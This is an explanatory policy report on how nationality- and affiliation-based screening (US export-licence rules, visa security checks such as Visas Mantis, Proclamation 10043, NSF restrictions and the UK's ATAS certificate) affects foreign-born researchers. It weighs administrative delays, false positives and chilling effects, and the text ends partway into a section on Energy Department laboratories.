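# Costs of nationality-based screening for international science and foreign-born researchers

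## What nationality-based screening is and whom it reaches

Nationality-based screening is any check, delay, refusal or investigation triggered by a person's citizenship or country of origin. Governments apply it to scientists and engineers to keep knowledge with military or strategic value from rival states. In the United States, where the main measures discussed here come from, it includes export licences for technology shown to foreign colleagues, security reviews of visa applications, bans on entering certain laboratories, and investigations of researchers with ties to China. The same kind of check could govern access to AI compute, the specialised chips and clusters used to train and run AI models.

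Nationality-based screening can reach a large population. According to *Export Controls* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, over 2 million foreign students and scholars studied at US universities in 2019. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) cites 2005 congressional testimony by the head of US counterintelligence that the vast majority of foreign students were there for legitimate study, while some sought sensitive technology for their home countries. Screening aimed at that minority therefore falls mostly on harmless people. Whether it is worth having depends on how much it harms them and the science they do, and on how much technology it keeps in the US.

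### Citizenship, birthplace, ethnicity and affiliation

Debates about screening often confuse four facts about a person: citizenship, place of birth, ethnicity, and the institution they work for, studied at or take money from. Affiliation-based screening is triggered by an institutional tie, so it can catch people of any nationality.

An American laboratory might include four foreign-born researchers: a Chinese-born US citizen, a Chinese-born permanent resident (green-card holder), a Chinese doctoral student on a visa, and a Canadian on sabbatical from a job at a Chinese university. Only the student and the Canadian are foreign nationals, meaning people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the country doing the screening.

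Citizenship decides most export-licence questions. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, even though nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military applications. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the export is to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt US citizens, permanent residents, and refugees and asylum holders with protected status. So the two Chinese-born researchers with a US passport or green card can read a controlled design file without a licence. The student needs a licence if sending the same file to China would require one. Releasing the file to the Canadian counts as an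 export to Canada, as would releasing it to a Chinese national who had become a Canadian citizen the year before.

Birthplace and past citizenship matter more for weapons technology, which the State Department controls under separate rules. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, releasing arms-related technical data counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The University of Pittsburgh tells its staff that the State Department also considers country of birth. The Chinese national who became a Canadian is thus Canadian for the Commerce Department and both Canadian and Chinese for the State Department. US citizens and permanent residents can normally work with controlled material of either kind, but some projects are open only to citizens.

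Affiliation can override nationality. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. In guidance from before 2013, BIS considers an Indian scientist on sabbatical from a listed Indian organisation. Because the scientist still works there, sharing technology with them counts as sharing it with the employer, so the American host needs a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one. Once a scientist has left the listed employer, the ordinary nationality rule applies again. By the same reasoning, if the Canadian's university is on the list, the Canadian faces a stricter licence requirement than the Chinese student.

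US research funders have also recently moved towards screening by affiliation. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of basic science, announced that it would no longer fund research in collaboration with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, adds that senior researchers on a grant could not hold a post with such an organisation or accept its support. NSF planned to introduce the policy in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that NSF had previously judged collaborations case by case.

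That policy restricts collaboration by institutional affiliation, not nationality. It would stop a Texas-born professor from using NSF money to work with the Canadian if the Canadian's university is on a list, but it would not affect the Chinese student unless the student had a tie to a listed institution. However, the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which summarises a report in the journal *Science*. For anyone who lives and works in China, an affiliation rule that broad works much like a country rule.

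None of these rules is triggered by ethnicity, but ethnicity can influence which researchers an investigator chooses to examine or which colleagues an administrator reports. That was a central complaint about the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Chinese-born US citizens can therefore come under scrutiny even though the licence rules do not apply to them, and so can American-born scientists with Chinese surnames.

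| Kind of rule | Chinese-born US citizen | Chinese-born permanent resident | Chinese doctoral student on a visa | Canadian working for a Chinese university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa check | No | No | Yes | Seldom; most Canadians need no visa |
| Licence for dual-use technology | No | No | Yes, as an export to China | As an export to Canada, or to the university if it is on the Entity List |
| Licence for arms-related data | No | No | Yes | As an export to Canada and to any country of earlier citizenship |
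| Project for US citizens only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSF policy on listed institutions | Only with a listed tie | Only with a listed tie | Only with a listed tie | Yes, if the university is on a list |
| Investigation of undisclosed foreign ties | Yes, as a grant holder | Yes, as a grant holder | Rarely, since few students hold grants | Mostly through US partners |

### The case for screening people, and the principle of open research

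The usual reason for screening people, rather than only securing documents, is that much technical knowledge is skill, which people take with them when they move. BIS justifies its licence reviews by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. In 2020 a US Assistant Secretary of State, cited by GAO, said that China seeks this know-how from American universities under its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian research at the service of the armed forces. Chinese state programmes that recruit scientists abroad provide an organised channel for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes these programmes, as well as past cases in which researchers hid foreign posts or distorted the review of grant applications.

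The opposing principle, that basic research stays open, took its present American form late in the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson studied the flow of US technology to the Soviet Union. It found that much had leaked, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. The Reagan administration cited that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

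The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded work, the government is to use classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. Unlike a nationality check, classification bars Americans without a clearance as well as foreign visitors, and it leaves unclassified information open to both.

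NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions set by US statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, reported that academics were relieved but found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that could let the administration tighten control again.

Export law puts the principle into practice through the fundamental research exclusion. Technology that arises during or results from research intended for publication is not subject to the dual-use controls, so nobody needs a licence to share it. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that this generally holds even for nationals of countries of concern, the states that a given rule lists as security risks (most often China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). The exclusion applies only if the researchers accept no limits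 on publication for proprietary or security reasons. Under BIS guidance, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts the paper.

Universities have built their compliance around this exclusion. When GAO staff visited 13 of them in 2006, officials said they did almost exclusively fundamental research, in fields that already included artificial intelligence and robotics. Most checked proposed contracts for clauses that would restrict publication. If export controls applied, they sometimes turned the contract down, staffed it only with people who could work without a licence, or sent it to an off-campus laboratory with tighter access. The exclusion therefore spares the Chinese student most licence applications, though the university may give up some work to stay within it. Officials in the export agencies saw so few applications from institutions with so many foreign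 students that they suspected some universities of misapplying the rules.

The exclusion removes a licence requirement, but it does not limit checks by consular officers or grant agencies, and most of the newer US measures work through grants. The Congressional Research Service explains that these "research security" policies cover fundamental research and target researchers' relationships and behaviour rather than the information they produce. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 set the pattern by requiring applicants for federal money to disclose their other sources of support. NSDD-189 is still in force, and JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, judged in 2024 that its principles remained valid. Yet researchers whose work is entirely open now face checks that the directive did not provide for.

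### Where a researcher can be checked

There are six main points, roughly in the order in which a career meets them.

- **Visa.** A consular officer can delay or refuse a researcher before arrival. Of the four researchers above, this mainly concerns the student.
- **Hiring.** BIS is explicit that the export rules do not regulate employment. An American firm may hire anyone with the right to work. But if the job involves controlled technology, the firm may need a licence before the new colleague can start on it, and some employers will weigh that when they choose between candidates.
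- **Access to a laboratory or machine.** Some facilities turn people away by nationality. Others admit them under a technology control plan, which sets out physical security, information security and personnel screening.
- **Release of technology.** This is the deemed export proper. The definition covers technology and source code but leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. A student who only runs a compiled program has not received a deemed export, while one who reads its controlled source code may have.
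- **Grant.** Funders check the applicant's collaborators as well as the applicant. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns faculty that, under criteria of March 2026, certain international collaborations and co-authorships can affect eligibility for defence funding.
- **Later investigation.** An agency can return to a project after the work is finished. R&D World reported that one institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to promise that authors of papers flagged for foreign co-authors would not work with those co-authors again. NASA told some grantees that they might have broken a law against using its funds for bilateral work with China.

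A Chinese-born US citizen passes the first four points freely, at least on paper, and meets the last two as any other American does.

Screening at the grant stage may soon widen. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a single rule for all federal grants. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the rule would block cooperation with any covered foreign country as well as any covered entity, including in projects with several international partners. Congress has barred the office from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

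### Four kinds of cost, and how researchers measure them

Screening creates administrative work for universities, firms and agencies, which spend hours on applications, contract reviews and control plans. It can also delay a project for months, even when the form took only an afternoon to fill in. Screening also leads to harmless people being flagged or refused, and statisticians call these people false positives. Agencies can count refusals, but they rarely learn which of the people they refused would have done no harm, so the number of false positives usually has to be inferred.

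The last cost is the chilling effect, in which people give up activities that no rule forbids because they fear suspicion or punishment. For example, a Chinese-born citizen might drop a lawful project with a former classmate in Shanghai. No office records that decision, so researchers have to compare what people did with what they would otherwise have done. Most of the evidence on the chilling effect comes from a method called difference-in-differences.

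The method needs two groups and two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that US scientists with Chinese co-authors published 6 papers a year before a crackdown and 5.5 after it. Similar scientists with European co-authors went from 4 to 4.5. Looking only at the first group suggests a loss of half a paper. Looking only at the later period suggests no harm at all, because the first group still publishes more. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

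(5.5 − 6) − (4.5 − 4) = −1

The estimated loss is one paper a year. It includes both the affected group's decline and the growth that group would probably have had without the crackdown, judging by the comparison group. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the crackdown, though they need not have started at the same level.

Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the policy, which is reassuring but not proof. Something else may have hit one group harder at about the same time. For example, the pandemic closed China's borders for far longer than Europe's, so researchers using data from after 2019 have to account for that difference. The policy may also have affected the comparison group. If scientists with European partners also grew nervous and cut back their foreign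 work, subtracting their change removes part of the effect being measured, and the estimate comes out too small.

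## Deemed-export licences: the procedure, the waiting time and the work

Suppose the Chinese doctoral student from the laboratory described above is about to join a new project, in which a company is paying the university to improve an infrared sensor. The company will supply unpublished design files and wants to keep the results secret. Before the student opens those files, the university has to work out whether sharing them would be a deemed export that needs a licence.

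### From classification to decision

The university first classifies the technology by looking for the sensor on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. Some sensors are on the State Department's arms list instead, and a different office licenses those. Exporters usually classify items themselves, but they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS closed 3,700 classification requests that year after an average of 201 days each, while the average licence application took 38 days.

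Next comes nationality. For the Chinese student, the university looks up the licence rules for China and any exceptions to them.

The university then checks whether an exclusion applies. In 2020 GAO listed three that matter on campus: published information, material taught in catalogue courses, and fundamental research. None of them applies here, because the files are unpublished and the university gives up the fundamental research exclusion by agreeing to keep the results secret. Even a fully open project can need a licence if it uses controlled technology, because the exclusion covers only the results of the research. Some technology has its own exemption. Since October 2022, US companies have been able to show Chinese nationals in the United States certain advanced-chip technology without a licence, according to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*,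 the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of an inspector general's audit.

Even BIS has had trouble applying these distinctions. In 2011 GAO described a misunderstanding about "use" technology, roughly the knowledge someone needs to operate and maintain controlled equipment. NIH applied for 37 deemed-export licences on BIS's guidance. BIS processed the applications over 17 months, then told NIH that it no longer needed to apply, although the definition had not changed.

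If the university needs a licence, it files an application that lists the technology, its classification number, the end use, the destination and the end user. For a deemed export, it adds the student's résumé, visa type and list of publications. One application can name several people, and one person may need several licences if the work involves several technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) repeats the agency's estimate that the application form takes 29.7 minutes. Most of the work comes earlier, when the university reads the contract, classifies the files and checks whether any exclusions apply.

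The review then follows a timetable, which a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sets out in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*:

- BIS has nine calendar days for its first review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies.
- Those agencies have 30 days to recommend a decision.
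- If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
- BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 calendar days of receiving it.

The 90-day limit excludes time spent in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question, so an application can take more than 90 days without breaking the limit.

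GAO's 2011 audit describes what the other agencies do in their 30 days. State looks for proliferation risks. Energy mostly relies on its national laboratories to assess nuclear and other technologies. Defense reviews technical and intelligence concerns, and may ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about individuals from certain countries. The FBI checks its records if BIS asks. Few cases end in a formal dispute. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, equal to about 1.6% of the 37,943 applications that BIS processed, and 45 of them went on to the higher committee.

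BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. It may return an application that lacks information or one for which the applicant did not need a licence, so a return is not a finding against the student.

### The conditions on an approval

GAO found that almost all deemed-export licences carry security conditions, which are meant to keep the person away from controlled technology that the licence does not cover. An employer usually meets these conditions through a technology control plan. For the student, the plan might put the sensor work in a locked room and the design files on a separate network, and list who may use each.

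The nine universities that GAO visited for its 2020 report used physical barriers of this kind and separate networks for researchers working with controlled data. One had software that warned the export control officer when a plan was about to expire. These costs last as long as the project does.

It is less clear how much the government checks that employers keep to the conditions. BIS set up a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing other priorities and a tight budget. It still had none when GAO reported in 2011. In 2025, officials at the other reviewing agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from export licences without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard provisions.

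### How long applicants wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an average processing time for all licence applications together in its annual reports. The latest figures are in the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. For earlier years, Export Law Blog compared processing times in 2010 and 2014, and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the head of BIS gave a separate average for China in testimony to Congress.

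| Period | Applications covered | Average days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | All | 31 | Export Law Blog |
| 2014 | All | 23 | Export Law Blog |
| Fiscal 2022 | All | About 40 | Shepardson |
| Fiscal 2022 | China only | About 77 | Shepardson |
| Fiscal 2023 | All | 38 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Calendar 2024 | All | 60 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Calendar 2025 | All | 62 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

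The average wait rose by more than 60% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while applications fell by about a fifth, to roughly 30,500. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the shutdown.

Staffing may be part of the reason. According to GAO, funded posts at BIS grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but the division that reviews licences went from 217 posts to 218. Over the same years the division took on firearms exports and much stricter controls on Russia and China.

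A 62-day wait for a licence takes up a sixth of a visiting researcher's one-year contract. The researcher can start work in the meantime, but only on tasks that involve no controlled technology.

None of these averages isolates deemed exports. BIS publishes separate deemed-export statistics, but the edition on its index page covers 2018 to 2022, so it ends before the slowdown. The student may well wait longer than the average. Nearly a third of the applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2023 were for less sensitive military items, mostly aircraft parts and electronics, and BIS approved 92% of them. The biggest buyers of these items were Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. By contrast, from 2004 to 2009, the most recent years that GAO analysed, most of the people licensed for deemed exports were from a few countries of concern, and most of the technology was in computing, telecommunications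 and electronics. A typical deemed export is therefore more like a China case than a shipment of aircraft parts to Japan.

### What companies reported in 2026

Two industry surveys from 2026 found far longer waits than the official average. CSIS ran one between January and March and received substantive answers from 31 export compliance professionals, mainly at large technology and semiconductor firms. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported an average review of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. Firms with China as a main export market reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others. These medians come from 20 and 7 firms respectively and cover all of their applications, not only those for China.

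Respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports, but CSIS does not put a number on them.

The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business with China, ran the other survey in July. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that seven of the 20 companies that answered the question (35%) cited delays in deemed-export licences. Some respondents described rejections they considered unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals, and research or development projects they could not fully staff. The report does not give the number of employees waiting or the length of their waits.

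Both samples are tiny and probably overrepresent firms with a grievance. CSIS recruited respondents through three industry associations and warns of self-selection, though it says the associations did not fund the research or influence the results. The council has a more direct interest, since its members would gain from faster licensing of sales to China, and it argues its case in the title of its report. Seven companies are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is among American employers.

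The surveys and the official average can both be accurate. BIS averages the applications it processed during the year, so one that has been pending for 18 months does not count until BIS closes it. In the council's survey, 31% of companies had licences pending for one to two years. Several respondents told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leadership. If that is right, the official average leaves out many of the longest waits.

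Average waits also depend on the mix of goods. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export older chips, or advanced chips to allies, based on figures the semiconductor industry's trade association collected from its members. That is longer than BIS's average for the year, but much closer to it than to the waits in the 2026 surveys.

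### How many people hold deemed-export licences

From fiscal 2004 to 2009, BIS licensed the release of technology to about 4,000 foreign nationals, or some 660 a year. Of these, 3,178 were nationals of 13 countries of concern that GAO examined closely, a wider group than the usual four. Over the same period, the US government approved about 1.05 million specialty-occupation (H-1B) visas in high-technology fields for people from those 13 countries, or roughly 330 visas for every person licensed.

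The ratio of people covered by licences to visas varied widely by country. One country had about 818,000 visas and 444 people covered by licences, while another had about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people covered. GAO withheld the names, but the visa numbers fit India and China, respectively. If so, a Chinese engineer was nearly 30 times as likely as an Indian one to need a licence and have an employer who obtained it.

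GAO thought that the gap between visas and licences might mean that many releases were unlicensed. Officials told it that small and medium-sized firms, especially in biotechnology, often did not know that the rule existed. The Commerce Department replied that the number of deemed-export licences was about right, because about 0.3% of ordinary export transactions need a licence, which is close to the ratio of licensed people to visas. GAO objected that the department had given no reason why the two proportions should match.

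GAO's objection seems fair, but its own comparison is not much stronger. An H-1B visa is a poor guide to whether a job involves controlled technology, and many software and biology jobs do not. The figures don't show how many of the million visa holders should have had licences.

### Why universities apply so rarely

BIS reviewed 680 applications from universities between 2014 and 2018, or 136 a year, which was less than 1% of all the applications it received. It approved 74%, denied eight, and returned nearly all of the rest without action. The denials concerned China, Iran and Russia.

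These figures, from GAO's 2020 report, cover physical shipments as well as deemed exports, and the shipments may well be the larger part. Chemicals, microorganisms, toxins and special materials were the biggest category, at 37% of applications. The United Arab Emirates was the most common destination among approvals, and Cuba had slightly more approvals than China. This pattern looks more like samples and field equipment going abroad than foreign students reading design files.

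So the number of deemed exports must be lower still. In 2018 about 170,000 Chinese students were taking degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in the United States. That year BIS approved five university applications for China, including any for shipments.

On one reading, the burden on universities is small. Most of those 170,000 students were attending lectures or working on projects covered by the fundamental research exclusion, so nobody needed to apply for a licence. When universities did apply, BIS almost never refused.

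The other reading is that universities avoid the licence by keeping foreign nationals away from controlled work. The low number of denials is consistent with this. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies seldom pay for an application they expect to fail. Similarly, a university that thinks a licence for the student is unlikely, or too slow, can give the sensor project to someone else. The student then loses the project, as they would after a refusal, but the decision does not appear in licensing statistics.

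There is some direct evidence of avoidance. In 2006, for example, universities told GAO that they had turned down contracts or staffed them selectively. But nobody appears to have counted how often this happens, and a university that does almost no controlled research has few such projects to keep people away from. Application counts cannot settle the matter, because they would be low in either case.

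The compliance work gives a better idea of the burden. All nine universities that GAO visited in 2020 required researchers to send proposals to an office that checks them for export controls, among other things. The association of university export control officers had more than 270 members, while all US universities filed an average of about 255 licence applications a year to BIS and the State Department, or roughly one per member. Most of these officers' time must therefore go into screening projects and running control plans. That work grows with the number of proposals, and it would remain even if BIS approved every application within a week.

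Misunderstandings add to the work. University officials complained that some Defense Department staff misread the term "fundamental research", and the department acknowledged that its officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently. GAO warned that these inconsistencies could continue to delay contracts and hinder legitimate research. It also found weaker compliance programmes at the two universities with the smallest research budgets, which have fewer projects to spread the cost of specialist staff across.

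On this evidence, the licence itself is a minor burden for universities, while the screening behind it is a moderate, permanent one. The number of foreign nationals who miss out on particular projects because of it is unknown. Companies are more exposed because they do proprietary work that the exclusion does not cover, so they have to apply for a licence or hire someone else.

### The legal trap for employers

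Hiring someone else can also be illegal, because the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. The Act protects US citizens, refugees, asylum holders and many permanent residents. It makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires the employer to discriminate. Export rules oblige an employer to find out whether a worker is a foreign national and, if so, of which country, but they seldom require discrimination. A firm that advertises a job for "US citizens only" because it handles controlled technology usually excludes permanent residents, refugees and asylum holders who need no licence.

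The Justice Department has reached settlements with several employers that made this kind of mistake:

- **Clifford Chance**, a law firm, agreed in 2018 to pay $132,000. It had kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document review because it misunderstood the State Department's arms export rules.
- **Honda Aircraft** agreed in 2019 to pay $44,626 over job advertisements that were open only to citizens, or only to citizens and permanent residents.
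- **General Motors** agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. It had combined its export check with its check of the right to work, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start.

The General Motors case shows how easily a careful employer can make a mistake. The company needed to know who was a foreign national for export purposes, a category that excludes permanent residents, whatever passport they hold. The safer course is to verify the right to work first, using whichever valid documents the worker chooses, and to ask the export questions separately.

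The Chinese student has less protection, because visa holders cannot claim discrimination by citizenship status under the act. An employer may therefore generally reject them all to avoid the licence process. Rejecting the Chinese applicants while accepting the French ones is riskier, because it can amount to discrimination by national origin, which is illegal under separate provisions. An employer worried about licensing thus has some reason to exclude every visa holder, including the many whose nationality would not trigger a licence requirement.

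Employers also face penalties if they check too little. GAO reported that between fiscal 2004 and 2009 the Commerce Department fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total for unlicensed releases to foreign nationals. The largest fine, for giving technical data to a single person, was $560,000. That fine is of the same order as the General Motors settlement, so an employer can't decide which way to err by comparing fines alone. A firm that handles little controlled technology may never notice the conflict, but a chip-design company with hundreds of foreign-born engineers has to follow both sets of rules for each of them.

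Getting advice may have become harder. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. In the council's survey, 45% of companies complained of limited outreach. But BIS reports that it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion among the people asking.

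The Justice Department's priorities have also shifted. In 2023 it sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and asylum holders from applying, refused to hire them, and wrongly cited export rules as the reason. In February 2025 the department moved to drop the case. The statute has not changed, but employers may now see less risk in turning away people they could lawfully hire than in failing to get a licence for someone who needs one.

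## Visa checks and laboratory access bans

An employer can give a researcher other work while a deemed-export licence is pending, but a researcher waiting for a visa check is usually still abroad and cannot start at all. A job at a government laboratory requires a second check after the visa check.

### Visas Mantis

The main US visa check of this kind is Visas Mantis, in which several agencies review applicants who might illegally pass on sensitive technology. Student visas came under suspicion after the September 2001 attacks because one hijacker had entered the country on a student visa. Zwetsloot (2020) notes in *US–China STEM Talent “Decoupling”* that student visa refusals rose sharply in the following years.

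A Mantis check formally depends on the applicant's field. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2005), a consular officer decides whether the applicant's background or plans could expose them to anything on the Technology Alert List, which the State Department bases on export control law. In practice, Chinese and Russian nationals accounted for about 76% of cases, and Chinese nationals alone for more than half.

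Applicants who needed no security check usually received their visa within 24 hours of being found eligible. If a check was needed, a consular officer temporarily refused the visa and sent a request to Washington, where the State Department's nonproliferation bureau and other agencies reviewed it. The department's consular bureau combined their answers into an opinion, and an officer at the embassy or consulate then made the final decision.

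In a random sample of cases involving science students and scholars from April to June 2003, GAO found that visa security checks took 67 days on average. The State Department put the average at 75 days in October 2003, and by November 2004 it had fallen to about 15. The last figure somewhat understates the wait because it leaves out cases that were still pending, but very long waits had also become rarer. GAO had earlier found 410 cases at seven posts that had been pending for more than 60 days. In October 2004, there were 63 such cases across all posts.

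Much of the delay had come from the FBI. The State Department used to wait for the FBI to clear every case, which took about 29 days on average, and the answer could take another six days to arrive. The FBI's step may therefore have accounted for up to 35 of the original 67 days, or fewer if other agencies were reviewing the same cases at the same time. Under a July 2004 agreement, the FBI still received the cases, but the State Department stopped waiting for a reply. The agreement also released a backlog of about 1,000 cases.

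The other changes were mostly administrative. The State Department set up a team of five to work only on Mantis cases and spent about $1 million on an electronic tracking system. Posts had previously relied on cables, and in autumn 2003 some 700 requests from Beijing never reached the FBI, which the consular bureau took about a month to discover. In November 2004 the remaining agencies cut their deadline from 15 working days to 10. Under the old deadline, the total processing time could not have fallen below about 20 calendar days.

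In February 2005 the government extended the validity of clearances from one year to up to four years for students and two for temporary workers and exchange visitors. Under the one-year limit, a student who went home every summer could need several clearances during one degree. The State Department expected the change to halve the number of cases. The FBI had resisted because it used the repeated checks to learn when people entered the country and what they planned to do there. It agreed once it got access to two government databases on foreign visitors and students.

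The check stayed in place, but the FBI could no longer delay a visa just by not responding. GAO did not test whether any risky applicants were approved as a result.

Officers sent in about 20,000 cases a year, and less than 2% ended in refusal, so there were at least 49 approvals for every refusal. By a rough calculation, those 49 people waited a combined nine years when each case took 67 days, and two years when each took 15 days, as in 2004. GAO reports that the information also helped agencies guard against illegal transfers even when the visa was issued. The agencies still got that information in 2004, when the wait was less than a quarter as long.

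Some of the checks were probably unnecessary. Consular officers had only a few minutes with each applicant, and those in Beijing generally had no scientific training. They told GAO they often did not understand entries on the list. For example, they did not know whether to refer everyone in advanced wireless communications, even people who worked for foreign multinationals. GAO warned that officers might refer some people needlessly and miss others who needed checking.

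Visas also remained short after the checks became faster. Chinese students and scholars received visas valid for at most six months and two entries, and officers had instructions to give those who went through Mantis three months and a single entry. Because a visa governs only entry, a student could stay in the United States and finish the degree after it expired, but one who left for a conference or a family emergency had to apply again. In 2004 the United States offered to extend these visas if China did the same for Americans. China agreed for tourists and business travellers but refused for students and scholars.

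### Limits on Chinese graduate students since 2018

In 2014 the United States and China agreed on student visas of up to five years. In June 2018 the State Department cut this to one year for Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and high-tech manufacturing. As before, the burden fell mainly on students who travelled. The permitted length of stay is separate from the visa's validity. CNA's *US limits stays of students, journalists* (2026) reports that the United States will limit students' stays to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates.

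The 2018 limit was mild compared with what the White House had discussed. According to Zwetsloot, the administration reportedly came close to banning Chinese students altogether, then decided that the cost to American universities would be too high.

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese researchers from entering the United States. It applies to Chinese nationals who seek student or exchange visas for graduate study or research and who have worked for, studied at, done research at or received funding from an institution that supports China's military-civil fusion strategy. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt, as are people in fields that do not contribute to the strategy.

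The proclamation therefore combines a nationality test with an affiliation test. It applies to a Chinese applicant who finished a degree at a listed military university in China years ago, but it would not apply to the Canadian from the earlier example, even with the same degree. Counting a past degree is harsher than the Entity List rule, which stops applying once a scientist leaves the listed employer.

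The government did not publish a list of the institutions it targeted, so outsiders had to guess how many people the rule would stop. Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. The State Department said in September 2020 that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas, and it refused about 2,000 applications under the proclamation in fiscal 2021. The number of refusals may understate the effect, because people who expect a refusal may not apply. The pandemic also makes that year's figure hard to interpret.

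Zwetsloot estimates that in 2018 American universities had about 41,000 Chinese master's students and 36,000 doctoral students in science and engineering, plus at least 30,000 postdoctoral and visiting scholars. The 2020 visa revocations equaled about 1% of that total. The proclamation has no expiry date, and President Biden left it in place.

Zwetsloot also points out that the policy debate focuses on students, although most known cases of worrying behaviour involve relatively senior scholars. Proclamation 10043 covers visiting researchers too, but it exempts anyone with a green card, which many senior scientists have.

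The SECURE STEM Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would drop the affiliation test. According to LegiPlex's summary, *US Federal House Bill HB6487* (2025), the bill would deny visas for work in critical research areas to nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and stop national laboratories from employing them.

### The British certificate

The United Kingdom requires some students and researchers to obtain a certificate through the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they apply for a visa. The scheme began in 2007 for postgraduate students in subjects that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It now also covers advanced conventional military technology, and it has applied to researchers since May 2021.

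Nationals of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore need no certificate. Everyone else in a listed subject needs one. This avoids one weakness of Visas Mantis, since no consular officer has to decide in a few minutes who needs checking. But the exemption depends only on nationality, so a Chinese student would need a certificate to work on infrared sensors in Manchester, while a Canadian employed by a Chinese university would not.

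The certificate is free, and the Foreign Office has advised applicants to allow at least four weeks, or longer in the busy months before the autumn term. The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the increase must come from the scheme's extension to researchers in 2021, which brought in many more applicants, so the figures do not show how much stricter the vetting became.

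### Getting into an Energy Department laboratory

Researchers with a US visa must pass a separate review to enter the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy. The laboratories work on nuclear weapons and a great deal of open science. Many run "user facilities", which are shared instruments such as X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside researchers can apply to use.

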